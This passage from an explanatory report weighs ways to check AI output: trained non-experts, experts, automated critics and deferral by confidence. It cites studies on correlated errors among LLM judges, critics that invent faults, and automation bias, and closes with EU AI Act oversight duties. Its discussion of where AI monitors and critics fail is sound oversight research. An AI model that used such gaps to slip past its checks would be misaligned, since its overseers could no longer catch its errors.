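On some questions, experts have little or no advantage to begin with. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants. When these five models tried each question four times, they got every answer in a group right for only 85.8% of the groups on average.

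These rates don't measure how often models make simple mistakes in ordinary work, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. People also made some mistakes on these questions. Four people tried the original question in each group, and only 90.8% of their answers were correct, even after the researchers had dropped any question that more than one of the four got wrong.

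People did best on questions about images and worst on maths and logic, while the models did the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. If a chatbot misreads a bar chart in the housing report, the charity manager can probably see the mistake as well as a housing economist can, so a course would only have to get the manager to look at the chart.

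Kelly and colleagues had participants answer the questions themselves, without seeing an AI answer, so the study did not test whether people catch such mistakes. Catching them could be harder than answering the questions, because in about 40% of the failures the model's answer was nearly right, such as a count that was off by one. Someone who reads "five mugs" and glances at a picture with four may well accept the answer unless they count the mugs.

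Knowing where a model has failed before may not help much either. A model that got one question wrong was only slightly more likely to fail on a close variant. Even if a chatbot has read one chart correctly, the manager still needs to check the next one.

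## When should work go to experts or automated critics instead?

A short course can't give the charity manager a housing lawyer's knowledge, but the manager could ask a housing lawyer or use an automated critic. An automated critic is a program, often a language model, that looks for errors in another system's output. Lawyers are expensive and critics make mistakes, so the choice depends largely on how many errors each would catch that the others would miss.

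### Five ways to divide the work

An organisation could leave all the checking to trained non-experts, to experts or to an automated critic. It could also have a critic help the non-experts by pointing out possible faults. Or it could use non-experts, a critic or both to screen the work, so that an expert reads only the items they flag.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty. An expert catches 90% of the faults they see. A trained novice catches 70% and wrongly flags 20% of sound items. A critic catches 80% and wrongly flags 15%. In the last two rows of the table, the expert reads anything that either the novice or the critic flags.

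| Who screens the items | Items the expert reads | Faults the expert catches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 45 |
| Trained novice | 225 | 32 |
| Critic | 183 | 36 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 351 | 42 |
| Both, if the critic catches every fault the novice does | 344 | 36 |

The novice flags 225 items, 35 faulty and 190 sound, and the expert catches 90% of the 35 faulty ones. If the novice's and critic's errors are independent, they both miss 6% of the faulty items (0.3 × 0.2), so 47 of the 50 reach the expert, along with 304 sound items.

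If the expert read everything, they would do 649 more readings than this and catch fewer than three more faults, which is about 240 extra readings for each extra fault. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but hardly for summaries of housing reports.

The expert's hit rate may not stay at 90%. About 16% of the items the novice forwards are faulty, compared with 5% of the whole set, so the expert should be less prone to the low-prevalence effect. But an expert who keeps receiving false alarms might start to dismiss the items the novice forwards.

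### Shared blind spots

If the critic catches every fault the novice does, adding the novice doesn't help the expert catch more faults. The expert still catches 36, the same as with the critic alone, but has to read about 160 more sound items. A second reviewer's value therefore depends more on whether they catch what the first one misses than on their hit rate.

Adding more critics often fails for this reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far language models that judge other models' work make the same mistakes. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

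n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Ten judges are therefore worth 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.21, or 4.8.

A correlation this small harms a pair much less. If it applied to the novice and the critic, about 10% of the faults would get past both of them instead of 6%, and the expert would catch about 41 instead of 42.

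*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found stronger correlations between judges' errors, and the best single judge did better than the panel's majority vote. Choosing a different kind of critic may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automated judge tended to be wrong about the same items, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. Organisations should therefore probably choose a critic from a different developer than the system being checked, but they shouldn't assume that the two make independent errors.

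A novice and an automated critic may both miss an error when catching it takes knowledge that the work itself doesn't contain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI models reviewed functions with one planted bug each. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a mistake about leap years, in every run. When the bugs broke conventions that only someone in the field would know, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. For a function that interpolated rates, all five reviews flagged something else and called the code correct. Detection by a panel of four models from three families also ranged from 0% to 100%.

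A novice who didn't know the convention would miss that bug too. But people often know things about their own work that a critic doesn't. The charity manager may know, for example, that the council redrew its housing districts last year, which makes the summary's comparison with earlier rents meaningless. This kind of knowledge makes a novice useful alongside a critic. Teaching the manager to look for errors the critic already finds would be largely wasted effort.

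The easiest way to measure the overlap is to have the novice and the critic check the same 50 planted errors. About three should go unnoticed by both if their misses are independent, and ten if the critic catches everything the novice does. Asking an expert to read a random sample of the unflagged items would be less efficient, because with independent misses the 649 unflagged items contain only three faults, and a sample of 100 would probably contain none. The planted-error test should also include some of the AI system's real mistakes.

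### When does training pay for itself?

Training pays for itself if

N × (F × M − R × E) > T

where T is the cost of training a person and N is how many thousand items they will review before the benefit fades. For every 1,000 items, F is the number of extra faults caught as a result of the training and R is the number of extra items the expert has to read. M is the cost of missing a fault, and E is the cost of having an expert read an item.

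Courses A and B, the two hypothetical courses at the charity, both raised the hit rate from 50% to 70%. Course B left false alarms at 20%, while Course A raised them to 38%. Suppose a missed fault costs £100 and an expert reading costs £5.

| Course and critic | Extra faults caught | Extra expert readings | Value per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course B, no critic | 9 | 10 | £850 |
| Course A, no critic | 9 | 181 | −£5 |
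| Course B, critic with independent errors | 1.8 | 2 | £170 |
| Course B, critic that catches every fault the novice does | 0 | 0 | £0 |

Course A isn't worth having even if it is free. If Course B costs £300 a person, it pays for itself after about 350 items when there is no critic, which is about 18 weeks for someone who reviews 20 items a week. With an independent critic, it takes about 1,760 items, or 88 weeks, by which time the person may have forgotten much of the course.

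The critic makes training less valuable because it catches most of the extra faults that training would have helped a novice find. This assumes the critic catches 80% of faults, so an organisation needs to test the critic as carefully as it tests its staff.

### What critics catch and what they invent

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI test of automated critics. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one. They then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on faulty code, using contractors' ratings of its comments as feedback.

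CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The bugs shouldn't have favored the critic, because OpenAI asked contractors to choose ones that a critic sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries.

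But CriticGPT also invented more faults and raised more trivial complaints than people did. The more problems it listed, the more real bugs it caught and the more false ones it reported.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews also contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones, in effect filtering out some of CriticGPT's false alarms but finding few extra bugs.

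McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its comments judged the answer seriously flawed 24% of the time. In a separate check without the critic, a second rater judged only 6% of "flawless" answers seriously flawed. The difference overstates how much the comments helped people notice faults, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. About three in four of the critic's reports also didn't lead to a much lower rating.

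OpenAI has since put automated review into daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that AI systems now write more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reports that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole code base instead of only the changed lines. Similarly, a critic needs both the housing report and the summary to catch the 14%.

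Positive reactions don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses, since developers can react only to the comments it makes. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model, Codex, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz also warns that developers could come to rely too much on the reviewer.

An automated critic can also draw an expert's attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who were given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but didn't find more of the serious ones. The reviews also didn't save them time.

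In science, automated critics now compare well with human experts in some respects. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average, so the score doesn't show who found more of a paper's faults.

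The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. In their comments on these mistakes, the scientists mentioned poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers and exaggerating minor problems. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned, which suggests that it can be useful to combine an automated critic with a person. However, two AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two humans, so a second AI reviewer would probably add less than a human one. Newer models may have fewer of these weaknesses, but their criticisms won't necessarily overlap less.

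The best recent results come from a narrower task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated critic on 1,285 replies that an AI assistant had given to surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic. The critic caught 322 of the 357 replies that doctors considered faulty (90.2%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 928 sound ones (5.4%).

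At those rates, the critic in the 1,000-item example would forward only 96 items, and the expert would catch about 41 faults. That is almost as many as with the novice and the weaker critic together, for about a quarter of the expert's time. The assistant and its critic used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the critic also had approved medical guidance and detailed rules for judging replies. Extra information can evidently make up for much of the disadvantage of using the same model.

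Many other critics would do worse than the one from Collaco and colleagues, which they had refined on 132 practice questions specifically for this assistant. The faulty replies also included cases where the assistant had found no answer, which should be easier to detect than a subtle medical error. The researchers still want doctors to review uncertain or risky cases.

### Passing on the items that AI is unsure about

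Another way to decide what people should read is to use the AI system's confidence in its own answers. In this approach, which researchers call learning to defer or selective prediction, the system handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. The person needs to be better than the system only on the cases they receive, even if the system is better overall.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI checker and online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable judgements that agreed with its most common answer. If 30 of 50 usable judgements called a sentence accurate, the checker's confidence was 60%.

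The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to the workers and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

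The gain is about 30 sentences out of 1,918. It may be a little smaller on new material, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using results on the same sentences. Still, the non-experts had to read only 15% of the material. Experts might have done better on the difficult sentences.

This method can't catch mistakes that the AI checker makes when it is confident. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the checker made about 236 errors, of which 125 were in sentences it was confident about, so more than half of its errors never reached a person. An organisation using this method would need another check on those sentences, such as having an expert read any where a mistake would be serious.

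### Helping the reviewer without leading them

The AI checker could also show people its work. Jain and colleagues gave different groups different combinations of its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. On the 280 difficult sentences, only the combination of search results and quotations made people reliably more accurate than those with no help (73.3% compared with 69.3%).

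People who saw the AI's evidence were correct more often than people without help when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and they did at least as well when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. The charity manager would probably learn more from a critic that showed the table from the housing report than from one that only labeled the summary correct.

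Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people who had seen the evidence judged the difficult sentences. Some of that increase may have come from practice, because many workers had taken part in earlier rounds. By a later round, individual workers' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though this may be because weaker workers had left. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. An aid that suits beginners can therefore make people less accurate once they have had practice.

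Other research also suggests caution about combining novices with AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told non-experts that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then had them judge its answers. Neither of two simple aids helped overall, although reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

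Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either alone. They found that people may have succeeded largely by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. This works only while people can answer some questions that the chatbot can't. The researchers cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

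Qazi and colleagues had more success with signals showing doctors when to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with prior AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each case.

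According to the trial's registration, three models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and their average rating determined the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% would average 75% and produce a red light.

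Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since the same doctors saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, we can't tell which signal helped. The accuracy figure might have made doctors more careful with every case, or the light might have directed them to the faulty ones. To find out, researchers would need four groups of doctors: one shown both signals, one shown only the accuracy figure, one shown only the light, and one shown neither. The score also combined sound and faulty cases, so the 7.6 points can't be read as an increase in the hit rate.

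The three rating models were GPT-5.1 itself, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because people had planted the errors, GPT-5.1 wasn't judging its own mistakes. It might be worse at spotting those, so the traffic light could be less reliable in ordinary use.

A novice, who often couldn't work out what was wrong, should probably treat a red light as a reason to ask an expert.

### Is it better to train people or to route the work?

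Training is worth considering partly because it is cheap. In the example without a critic, Course B repays its cost after only a few hundred items, and the charity's staff have to read the summaries anyway. They also know what the charity needs and which figures matter most. If an update made the critic worse, trained staff might notice, but an expert who saw only flagged items would never see the faults it had started to miss.

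People may stop looking for faults themselves once they have an automated critic. OpenAI's contractors mostly edited the critic's list instead of adding to it. To counter this, staff can record their own verdict before they see the critic's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which asking people for an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI. The extra step takes time, so it may make sense only for important work or for a sample of items.

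Routing can bring larger gains than training. In the example, Course B raises the number of faults caught from about 23 to 32, while giving an untrained novice an independent critic raises it to about 41. Routing also depends less on memory, because a rule such as sending every statement about the law to a lawyer can be written down.

But the critic in this example sends the expert 134 more items. If the expert has time to review only 200 of the 1,000, the combination that catches 42 faults isn't possible, and using the critic alone is the best arrangement in the table. A routing rule can also go out of date when the AI system or its critic changes, so someone has to keep testing it.

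The two approaches work best together when training teaches people what to pass on. The charity manager can easily tell that a sentence is about eviction law, even without knowing whether it is right. Learning to recognise which claims need an expert should take much less time than learning enough law to check them.

### What EU law requires

Organisations in the European Union must consider a legal duty as well as cost when making this decision. The EU's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the regulation, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened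 smaller ones.

The Act sets a stronger duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring and education. *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the Act as amended, shows that Article 26 still requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. An automated critic could help with this oversight, but the organisation couldn't rely on it alone.

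The European Union has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A charity that uses a chatbot to summarise housing reports would probably have only the literacy duty, which it could meet with a general course on AI. Such courses have done little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.
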